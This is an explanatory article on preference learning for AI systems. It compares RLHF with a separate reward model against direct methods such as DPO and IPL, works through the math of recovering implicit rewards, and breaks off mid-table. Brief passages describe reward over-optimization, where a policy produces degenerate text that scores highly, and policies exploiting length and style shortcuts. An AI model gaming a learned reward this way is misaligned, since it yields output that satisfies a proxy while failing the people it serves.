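# What Alignment Gives Up When No Separate Reward Model Is Learned

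## What does it mean to learn an objective separately, and why do some methods not do it?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on human judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer, a fair summary or a robot that scrambles an egg. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate model to score behavior and then train the system to earn high scores. They can also train the system directly on the judgments, without a separate scoring model. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023.

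The classic method stores the system's intended objective in a separate reward model, while the direct method encodes it only as a change in the system's own weights. Both methods start from the same data and, under textbook assumptions, produce the same behavior, so it isn't obvious what the direct method gives up.

A policy is the model that acts or answers, described by the probability it gives each action or response. For a prompt $x$, a language model assigns probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$. A preference comparison is a judgment that one of two responses, or one of two stretches of behavior, is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa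 and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer, and the training data include that choice but not the reason for it.

### From comparisons to a score

To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

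$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the gap is 0, people are equally likely to pick either response. When it is 1, they pick the better response about 73% of the time, and when it is 2, about 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

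Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

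The model uses probabilities because human choices are noisy. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two options' rewards grows, but real people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

### The two-stage pipeline

Researchers first learned the reward separately to reduce the amount of human feedback that training required. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and shifts toward whatever earned more reward, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. Christiano and colleagues trained one neural network as the policy and a second to estimate the reward. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds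 over each pair, and the second network learned from their choices to score behavior they hadn't compared. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behavior for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

Five years later, OpenAI built its InstructGPT models on the same plan. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this version, which became standard for language models. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labelers had written, and two more stages followed.

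In the first stage, the team fitted the reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, whose final layer the team replaced with one that outputs a single number. When the team trained such models on rankings from four fifths of the labelers, the models predicted 72.4% of those labelers' choices and 69.6% of the other labelers' choices. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

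In the second stage they trained the policy against that score. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty for moving. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts the policy slightly toward responses with higher adjusted scores, and the loop repeats with new responses. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

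The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) prints samples from a model that was rewarded for positive sentiment without any penalty. The samples are similar to "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the sentiment scorer gave them an average of about +8.0. This is usually called over-optimization, meaning that the learned score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

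The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with $\beta$ at 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 when the reward model was large, on the argument that a better reward model is harder to over-optimize and so needs a weaker KL penalty.

### The best policy for a given reward

For any fixed reward, the policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula. The derivation is short, and DPO rests on it.

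Write $\rho_\pi(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which a policy makes a response more or less likely than the reference does. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \rho_\pi(y)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, so both terms of the objective fit inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_\pi(y)\big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, everything then fits under one logarithm, with $w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ in the denominator:

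$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log \big(\pi(y\mid x) \,/\, w(y)\big)\Big]$$

This looks like the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best $\pi$ ought to be the denominator itself. One repair is necessary, because the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum,

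$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

makes it a proper distribution. The division also leaves a stray $\log Z(x)$ in the objective, but that term does not depend on $\pi$ and cannot affect which policy wins. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference policy, multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale.

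Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to 2.79, which is $Z$, and dividing by it gives the last column. The best answer, C, has gone from least likely to most likely, but the policy still gives A almost a fifth of the time. Average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.32 leaves a net value of 1.03. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but its KL penalty would be 1.61, leaving a net value of 0.39, which is worse than leaving the reference policy alone. These results depend heavily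 on $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ the new probabilities would be 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, close to the reference policy's, and at $\beta = 0.5$ they would be 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

### How DPO removes the reward from the formula

With three answers, anyone can compute $Z$ on paper. With a language model the sum runs over every text the model could possibly write, which is why the two-stage pipeline creeps toward the optimum by sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way never to need the sum. They solved the formula for the reward, which brings back the ratio $\rho$, now for the optimal policy:

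$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley-Terry compares two responses to the same prompt and looks only at the gap between their rewards, so the term appears on both sides and cancels. That leaves the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of two policies. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\pi^*$ stood, and asking as before that the recorded choices be as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss, with $\rho_\theta$ as the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to the reference:

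$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from earlier with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. That quantity is called the implicit reward, which raises the question of whether one can recover a usable reward from a finished policy. Training is now a classification problem of predicting which of two responses the person preferred. The program computes the probability of each response under the policy and under a frozen copy of the reference, then adjusts the policy, without generating any text. Lambert writes the core of the method in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course.

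At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and each response in a pair has an implied probability of one half of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrong the current ordering is. The weight starts at one half and falls to 0.12 once the implicit reward puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, after which the pair has little further influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

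The loss constrains only the difference between the two log ratios, so the probability of the preferred response can fall during training, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert reports a training run on a small open model, Olmo 1B, in which the preferred responses became less likely while the margin widened. The three-answer case shows where the lost probability can go. Suppose the data held comparisons between A and B only. The policy 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 would fit them perfectly, and so would 0.05, 0.08, 0.87, because B has gained on A by the same factor in both. In the second policy, C would have absorbed the probability lost by A and B, although no one had judged C. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons would also lack data on C, and its score for C would have to be generalized from A and B, but someone could inspect that score before the policy trained on it.

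### Actions that come in sequence

All of this treats a response as one act with one score. A robot or a game-playing agent takes many actions in a row, and a good one may pay off only later. Reinforcement learning deals with the delay through a Q-function: $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. The Bellman equation ties it to the reward,

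$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $V(s')$ is the expected total from there onward, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Moving a gripper toward a can might earn no reward in itself and still have a high Q-value, because lifting the can comes next. A reward function therefore judges the step alone, while a Q-function also folds in what the environment and the policy will make of it. When a chat response counts as a single action, nothing comes next and the two coincide. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, do for Q-functions roughly what DPO does for language models, fitting the Q-function to comparisons without ever training a reward network.

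### Why people drop the reward model

The most obvious reason to skip a separate reward model is to save memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models that classic RLHF keeps in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well a half-finished response is likely to turn out. DPO needs only the policy and the reference. In robotics, the saving depends on the comparison. Hejna and Sadigh's networks had about 279,000 parameters, a tenth of the 2.9 million in a rival method that used a large transformer as its reward model, but only a fifth fewer than the 348,000 in a method with an ordinary small reward network.

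Tuning may be the bigger burden. A reward model has its own architecture, learning rate and stopping point, and mistakes in these carry over into the policy. Hejna and Sadigh varied how long they trained the reward model and found that both too little and too much training made the final policy worse. Finding the right length takes a held-out set of comparisons, which are expensive to collect. Their own method replaces all these settings with a single number that controls regularization. Its results also varied less from run to run, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points across eight benchmark tasks, against 8.2 for their well-tuned version of the two-stage method. They concede that the implicit reward keeps shifting while the policy learns, and that this sometimes makes training less stable.

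Another difficulty is the reinforcement learning loop, which must generate text throughout training and has a reputation for breaking. Lambert recalls that in May 2023, when the DPO paper came out, many groups working openly were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most models that people called aligned had only learned to imitate demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues ran into the problem too. They tested a public dialogue model that someone else had trained with PPO and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base model.

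DPO's results gave people little reason to put up with the extra work of PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters comparing the two directly chose DPO 58% of the time. In a test where the true reward was known (a sentiment classifier), DPO earned more of it than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself. A flawed reward model can't explain that last result, so it points to the difficulty of the optimization. The tests used models of at most 6 billion parameters and PPO setups from early 2023, so they are better evidence that DPO performed well for the effort it required than that it can outperform PPO when both are at their best.

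Another reason people give sounds more like a safety argument, which is that without a separate scorer, the policy has nothing to exploit. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, introduces DPO by noting that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can do great damage to the policy. The argument holds only in the narrow sense that DPO has no loop in which the policy generates new samples and is rewarded for exploiting the scorer's errors. The policy still learns from the comparisons, including whatever biases the judges had. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which policies picked up shortcuts such as response length and style, both with and without a separate reward model.

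DPO is still in use. Lambert's examples of models trained with some form of it include Olmo 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, both from November 2025, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, from December 2025. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. Nvidia's recipe is a hybrid, because it used a reward model to score the data before training on it with DPO.

### What the reward model was for

A reward model has uses beyond training one particular policy. It can label new data, by scoring responses that no human has judged or rescoring old ones after the objective changes. It can support on-policy training, where the policy learns from responses generated by its current version. It can also select the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses at inference time, and evaluate other policies, including ones that had nothing to do with its own training.

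The InstructGPT project shows how easily one reward model can be put to several of these uses. Its reward model scored fresh responses to 31,000 unlabeled prompts during PPO, which combined labeling with on-policy training. Ouyang and colleagues also used it to choose which version of their imitation-trained model to keep, to select checkpoints of two rival models for comparison, and to judge a contest between two authors, who each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts. Choosing among sampled answers, the one use missing from InstructGPT, was a baseline in the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues drew up to 128 responses per query and found that the method performed well but required too much computation to deploy. They also left open whether a DPO policy could learn as much from unlabeled prompts by labeling them itself.

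Malomgré and Simoens (2026) make a larger claim that goes beyond these practical uses. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that engineers can inspect and correct a separately stored objective and carry it over to the next model, and that methods which merge the objective into the policy lose these benefits. They call the loss "Alignment Waste" and consider DPO an especially clear case, since it stores preferences in the policy's weights, where correcting them means retraining. Their paper comes from a conference track for speculative ideas and proposes a design more than it tests one. They also criticize classic RLHF. It does store a reward model, but in their account the reward and the policy adapt to each other during training, which makes the stored model unstable and of little use to anyone else. They want engineers to learn the reward from expert data with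 no policy in the loop.

They assume that a reward model holds the system's aims and leaves its abilities in the policy. But InstructGPT's reward model began as a copy of a language model with the last layer removed. To score an answer about South African politics, it has to contain some information about the subject.

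## Can the reward be recovered from a policy trained without one?

The reward can mostly be recovered from a DPO policy. Anyone who has the policy and its reference model can calculate the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, but not the constant that is added to the reward of every answer to that prompt. The reward can also be recovered for a robot, or any other agent that takes a sequence of actions, but this requires knowledge of the environment as well as the trained system.

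### Recovering the reward from a DPO policy

In the three-answer example, where $\beta$ was 1, someone who has never seen the rewards can divide each answer's trained probability by its reference probability, take the logarithm and multiply by $\beta$. The result is that answer's implicit reward.

| Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
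| A | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.97 | 2 |

Every implicit reward is 1.03 lower than the true one, so the implicit rewards preserve the exact differences in reward between answers. The missing amount is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which here is the logarithm of 2.79, the factor used to rescale the probabilities.

That constant equals the highest net value, reward minus KL penalty, that any policy can reach on the prompt, which was 1.03 in the example. If all three answers had been worth 5 points less, the best policy and its log ratios would have been the same. A developer can therefore use a DPO policy to rank answers to one question, but not to find the questions on which even the best answer is poor.

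Like DPO, an explicit reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so its training data don't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. Its scores look comparable across prompts, but any basis for comparing them comes from how the network happens to generalize, so the practical loss from using DPO is smaller than it first appears.

Recovering the reward requires the trained policy, the reference model, the value of $\beta$, and a policy that fits the comparisons well. Without the reference, the reward can't be separated from the probabilities the model assigned before training. Suppose the reference had given the three answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With the same rewards, the trained policy would give 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, so ranking the answers by probability would reverse their order by reward. The reference matters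 less in some settings. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes log-ratio scorers for mathematical solutions that were as accurate without the reference, at least for the models and tasks tested.

The value of $\beta$ sets the scale of the recovered reward but doesn't change the order of the answers. If someone uses 0.1 where the true value was 1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers shrinks to 0.1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the better answer drops from 73% to 52%.

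How well the policy fits people's choices matters most, because the formula returns a reward for any policy. For an untrained copy of the reference policy, it returns zero for every answer. For a badly trained policy, it returns the reward under which that policy would be the best possible. The recovered reward therefore describes people's preferences only as far as the policy learned to reproduce those choices.

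### An objection to the formula

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that rewriting the reward as a ratio of two policies has drawbacks that DPO's users overlook. They call a policy optimal if it gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. For example, if people prefer A to B two times out of three, an optimal policy gives A twice as often as B.

Suppose the optimal probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference policy already has them. Training should leave the policy unchanged. But DPO with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the reference by the preferences in the data, which counts the same preferences twice, so its loss is lowest at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Hu and colleagues prove a general version for every loss in a broad family that includes DPO, under mild assumptions about the labels. If training moves the policy closer to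 optimal on prompts where the reference was poor, it also moves the policy away from optimal on prompts where the reference was already right.

They also simulated the same three answers with a $\beta$ of 0.00001, small enough that the data should dominate. DPO put practically all the probability on the most popular answer. Their own method, EXPO, which fits the policy's probabilities to the preferences without taking a ratio to the reference, settled close to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

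Neither result has much to do with the missing reward model. DPO targets the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, so a two-stage pipeline with a perfect reward model and perfect reinforcement learning would also produce probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A developer who wants the best answer every time may want the probability to concentrate. Hu and colleagues accept that the right target depends on the application.

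They also observe that many preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so the loss is computed as if people preferred the winner 100% of the time. The loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, to 0.007 at a gap of 5, but never reaches zero. A perfect fit would need an infinite gap, whatever the reference policy or $\beta$. Training runs stop far short of that because developers end them early or penalize large weights, so the size of a recovered gap depends partly on when the run ended.

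An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs with the same loss also has this tendency. But its developers can examine its scores and choose $\beta$ to suit them before training a policy, whereas in DPO the gaps grow as the policy trains.

Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. When GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the ones people had preferred, it chose the model's reply more often for EXPO than for DPO. But developers who switch to EXPO can no longer easily recover a reward from the policy. An EXPO policy doesn't maximize reward minus a KL penalty, so its log ratio to the reference no longer equals the reward behind the comparisons.

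### Recovering the reward from a Q-function

Inverse preference learning (IPL), the method of Hejna and Sadigh, leaves developers with a Q-function, in which the reward is mixed with the expected future. To isolate the reward, one rearranges the Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

This is the inverse Bellman operator. For a fixed policy in a fixed environment it is one-to-one, meaning that each reward function has exactly one Q-function and each Q-function exactly one reward function. To see why, write all the Q-values as one long list $Q$, all the rewards as a list $r$, and let the matrix $P^\pi$ hold the probability of moving from each state and action to each possible next state and action. The operator becomes $r = (I - \gamma P^\pi)Q$, so every $Q$ gives one $r$. In the other direction,

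$$Q = r + \gamma P^\pi r + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 r + \dots$$

which is the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, plus the reward two steps later, and so on. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum converges to a single answer.

IPL uses the operator during training. For two recorded segments of behavior that a person has compared, the program computes the reward the current Q-function implies at each step, sums these rewards over each segment, and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then adjusts the Q-function to make the person's choice more probable. Between these adjustments, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the estimate of $V$, so that the Q-function comes to describe a better and better policy. If each response is a single action with nothing after it, $V(s')$ drops out, and with a suitable choice of reinforcement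 learning algorithm, IPL becomes DPO.

Sequences of actions create a problem that DPO doesn't have. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length, but it raises every Q-value by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Many reinforcement learning algorithms push the Q-function toward its maximum, and if rewards can keep rising without worsening the fit to the preferences, there may be no maximum. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the square of the implied rewards, which holds them near zero and, in the simplest settings, provably leaves only one solution. Removing the penalty made the results much worse. The table gives normalized scores on four of their eight benchmark tasks, next to their own tuned version of the two-stage method with a separate reward network.

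| Task | IPL | IPL without the penalty | Separate reward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping | 73.6 | 10.4 | 70.2 |
| Two-legged walking | 59.9 | 4.9 | 68.8 |
| Lifting a cube | 87.2 | 52.6 | 90.0 |
| Moving a can | 57.6 | 13.8 | 53.6 |

Each of the eight tasks used between 100 and 500 human comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal or better on six, including near-ties. Its average score was higher on two, and its mean over all eight was 79, against 84 for the separate reward network. Most of that difference comes from a second hopping dataset, where IPL scored 75 and the reward network 103. The two methods were also close on another set of robot tasks, which used up to 4,000 comparisons generated by a script. IPL reached 90% at pressing a button, against 78% for the reward network, and 66% at sweeping an object into a hole, against 71%.

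IPL's parameter savings grew when Hejna and Sadigh used very small networks. With about 14,000 parameters in total, the two-stage method could no longer fit the data properly. It needed about 35,000 to begin to match IPL with 14,000.

Hejna and Sadigh concede a more serious problem for anyone who wants the reward itself, which is that it shifts during training. This happens because the Q-function has to fit the comparisons and find the best policy at the same time. They suspect this is why IPL's scores on some tasks peaked well before the end of training. The proof that IPL settles on a single reward assumes a table with one entry for every state and action, but their experiments used neural networks.

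### What happens when the environment changes

A recovered reward also depends on facts that have nothing to do with anyone's preferences. Suppose a robot moves its gripper toward a can. The Q-value of this action is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next state has a value of 4. The reward is then

$$5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$$

Now someone oils the table, the can becomes harder to pick up, and the value of the next state falls to 2. With the old Q-value, the same formula gives

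$$5 - 0.9 \times 2 = 3.2$$

The reward for moving the gripper seems to have more than doubled, although no one's preferences have changed. A developer with a stored reward function would keep the reward of 1.4 and recompute the Q-value for the oily table. A developer with only the Q-function can do the same, but first has to recover the 1.4, which requires the old environment, or a good record of it, and the value estimates for that environment. DPO's log ratio doesn't have this weakness when a whole response counts as one action, because the formula doesn't include a next state.

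Contrastive preference learning, proposed by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues later in 2023, leaves even less of the reward to recover. It assumes that people judge behavior by its advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. This assumption has some appeal because people will prefer a clip of a gripper moving toward a can to a clip of it moving away, even if the first clip contains no reward. If the ideal policy also gets a small bonus for randomness, its log-probabilities are proportional to its advantages. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons, with a loss much like DPO's and without a Q-function.

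Advantages can be recovered from a policy trained without a separate reward model, but rewards cannot. An action with a Q-value of 5 in a state with a value of 4.5 has an advantage of 0.5, and so does an action with a Q-value of 50 in a state with a value of 49.5. Converting advantages into rewards requires the value of every state, which the method never learns.

### Using the implicit reward for more training

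Rafailov and colleagues had wondered whether a DPO policy could label new data for itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using a method they called DICE. They started with two public DPO-trained models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The program computed each answer's implicit reward, marked the highest as the winner and the lowest as the loser, and ran DPO again on the new pairs. The improved model then repeated the process. The lost constant doesn't affect the ranking, because the program only compares answers to the same prompt.

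Chen and colleagues measured success with AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own and corrects for length. After two rounds, the smaller model's win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and the larger one's from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two more rounds of DPO on the original comparisons instead lowered the smaller model's win rate to 5.0% and raised the larger one's to only 21.0%.

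The raw implicit reward would not have achieved this. It gave long answers such high scores that the higher-scoring answer in each pair was on average 1,031 characters longer than the other. When the team trained the smaller model on those labels alone, its win rate after one round was 13.3%, hardly better than at the start. Subtracting a small penalty for each character brought the average length difference to about zero and the win rate to 18.9%. The team also mixed in an equal share of the original comparisons to keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes. Improvement stopped after about three rounds.

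In a side test on 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 70% of the time, compared with 62% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues add that explicit models do better across a wider range of tasks when trained on plenty of comparisons.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the same formula for a different purpose. A program can check a language model's final answer to a math problem, but the check doesn't show which steps helped, and paying people to grade each step is expensive. Their method, PRIME, uses a second copy of the starting model as a scorer, $\pi_\phi$, and defines the reward of an answer as $\beta \log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They train the scorer to give high rewards to answers that pass the check and low rewards to those that fail.

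The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, which are words and word fragments. The scorer therefore gives a reward for every token, even though nobody has graded individual tokens. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token's reward is $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035, at PRIME's setting of $\beta$. The policy trains on these small rewards together with the result of the check, and the scorer keeps training on the policy's newest answers.

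After 240 training steps, the model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% over seven tests of mathematics and programming, against 36.9% for a model trained on the checks alone. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 680 seconds, against 531 for the simpler method, so the total time fell by about half. Updating the scorer was essential. When Cui and colleagues froze a scorer they had already trained on 500,000 extra examples, it was accurate at first but got steadily worse as the policy changed.

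PRIME's scorer is a separate model, so it is an explicit reward model whose reward is expressed as a log ratio, as in DPO. Its success shows that a log ratio can work well as a reward, but not that a finished policy contains a good one. A model can also improve at scoring solutions without improving at producing them. In the experiments in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, the log-ratio models that helped most in selecting solutions did not become better at solving problems, and the only log-ratio model that did was the worst at scoring.

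*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents that take many actions in a row. Its scorer learns from pairs of whole attempts, with a loss like DPO's, and gives each action its own reward.

### Rewards in language models that never saw a comparison

If a policy trained on comparisons contains a reward, a policy trained on ordinary text might contain one too. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows that a standard method for inferring rewards from expert behavior amounts to the usual next-token training plus an extra term, and extracts reward functions from models trained that way. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model,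 which the paper calls the endogenous reward.

A language model chooses a token by computing a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiating the logits, and rescaling them to sum to 1. An agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness chooses its actions by the same formula, with Q-values in place of logits. If the logits are Q-values, the inverse Bellman operator will turn them into rewards. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the proof assumes the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations and each token leads to one definite next state. The second assumption holds because the next state is the text so far with the token added.

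A little algebra shows what kind of reward this is. Let $f(s,a)$ be the logit of token $a$ after text $s$, and let $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{f(s,a)}$. Without discounting, the reward for the token is $f(s,a) - V(s')$. The log-probability of the token is $f(s,a) - V(s)$, so the reward can also take the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

When the endogenous reward is summed over a whole answer, the $V$ terms cancel between neighboring tokens. If $V$ is zero after the last token, the sum is the answer's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks complete answers to one prompt in the same order as the model's probabilities. A popular mistake will outrank a rarely stated truth if the training text made the mistake more likely. The assumption of nearly optimal demonstrations rules out such cases, but a large sample of the internet doesn't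 satisfy it.

The rewards for individual tokens are even less certain. *LC-ERD* (2026), a method that builds on endogenous rewards, includes a proof that logits are Q-functions because next-token training and reward inference have the same set of solutions. But adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text leaves every probability there unchanged, so next-token training can't determine the constant. These constants change the reward for each token. In the total reward for an answer, they all cancel except the one for the prompt, leaving the same ambiguity as in DPO.

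One can also infer a reward from a model's outputs instead of its logits. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the outputs of an RLHF-trained model as expert demonstrations and fits a new reward to them, using the internal features of the base model. This method needs neither $\beta$ nor the assumption that training reached its optimum, but it does require training a separate reward model on the policy's outputs.

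## Does an implicit reward judge new answers as well as an explicit one?

An implicit reward usually makes more mistakes than an explicit one trained on the same comparisons when it judges answers unlike those in the training data, especially answers that express a familiar idea in new words. It has sometimes done better on subjects far from the training data, such as computer code.

Researchers measure this with ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the judge preferred. Random guessing would get 50%, and disagreement among the judges prevents perfect accuracy on most human data.

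### Familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward from each of three language models, which had 2 or 7 billion parameters, separately on three datasets: public votes on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 picked the winners. They tested every reward on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three training datasets.

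| Starting model | Familiar data, implicit | Familiar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

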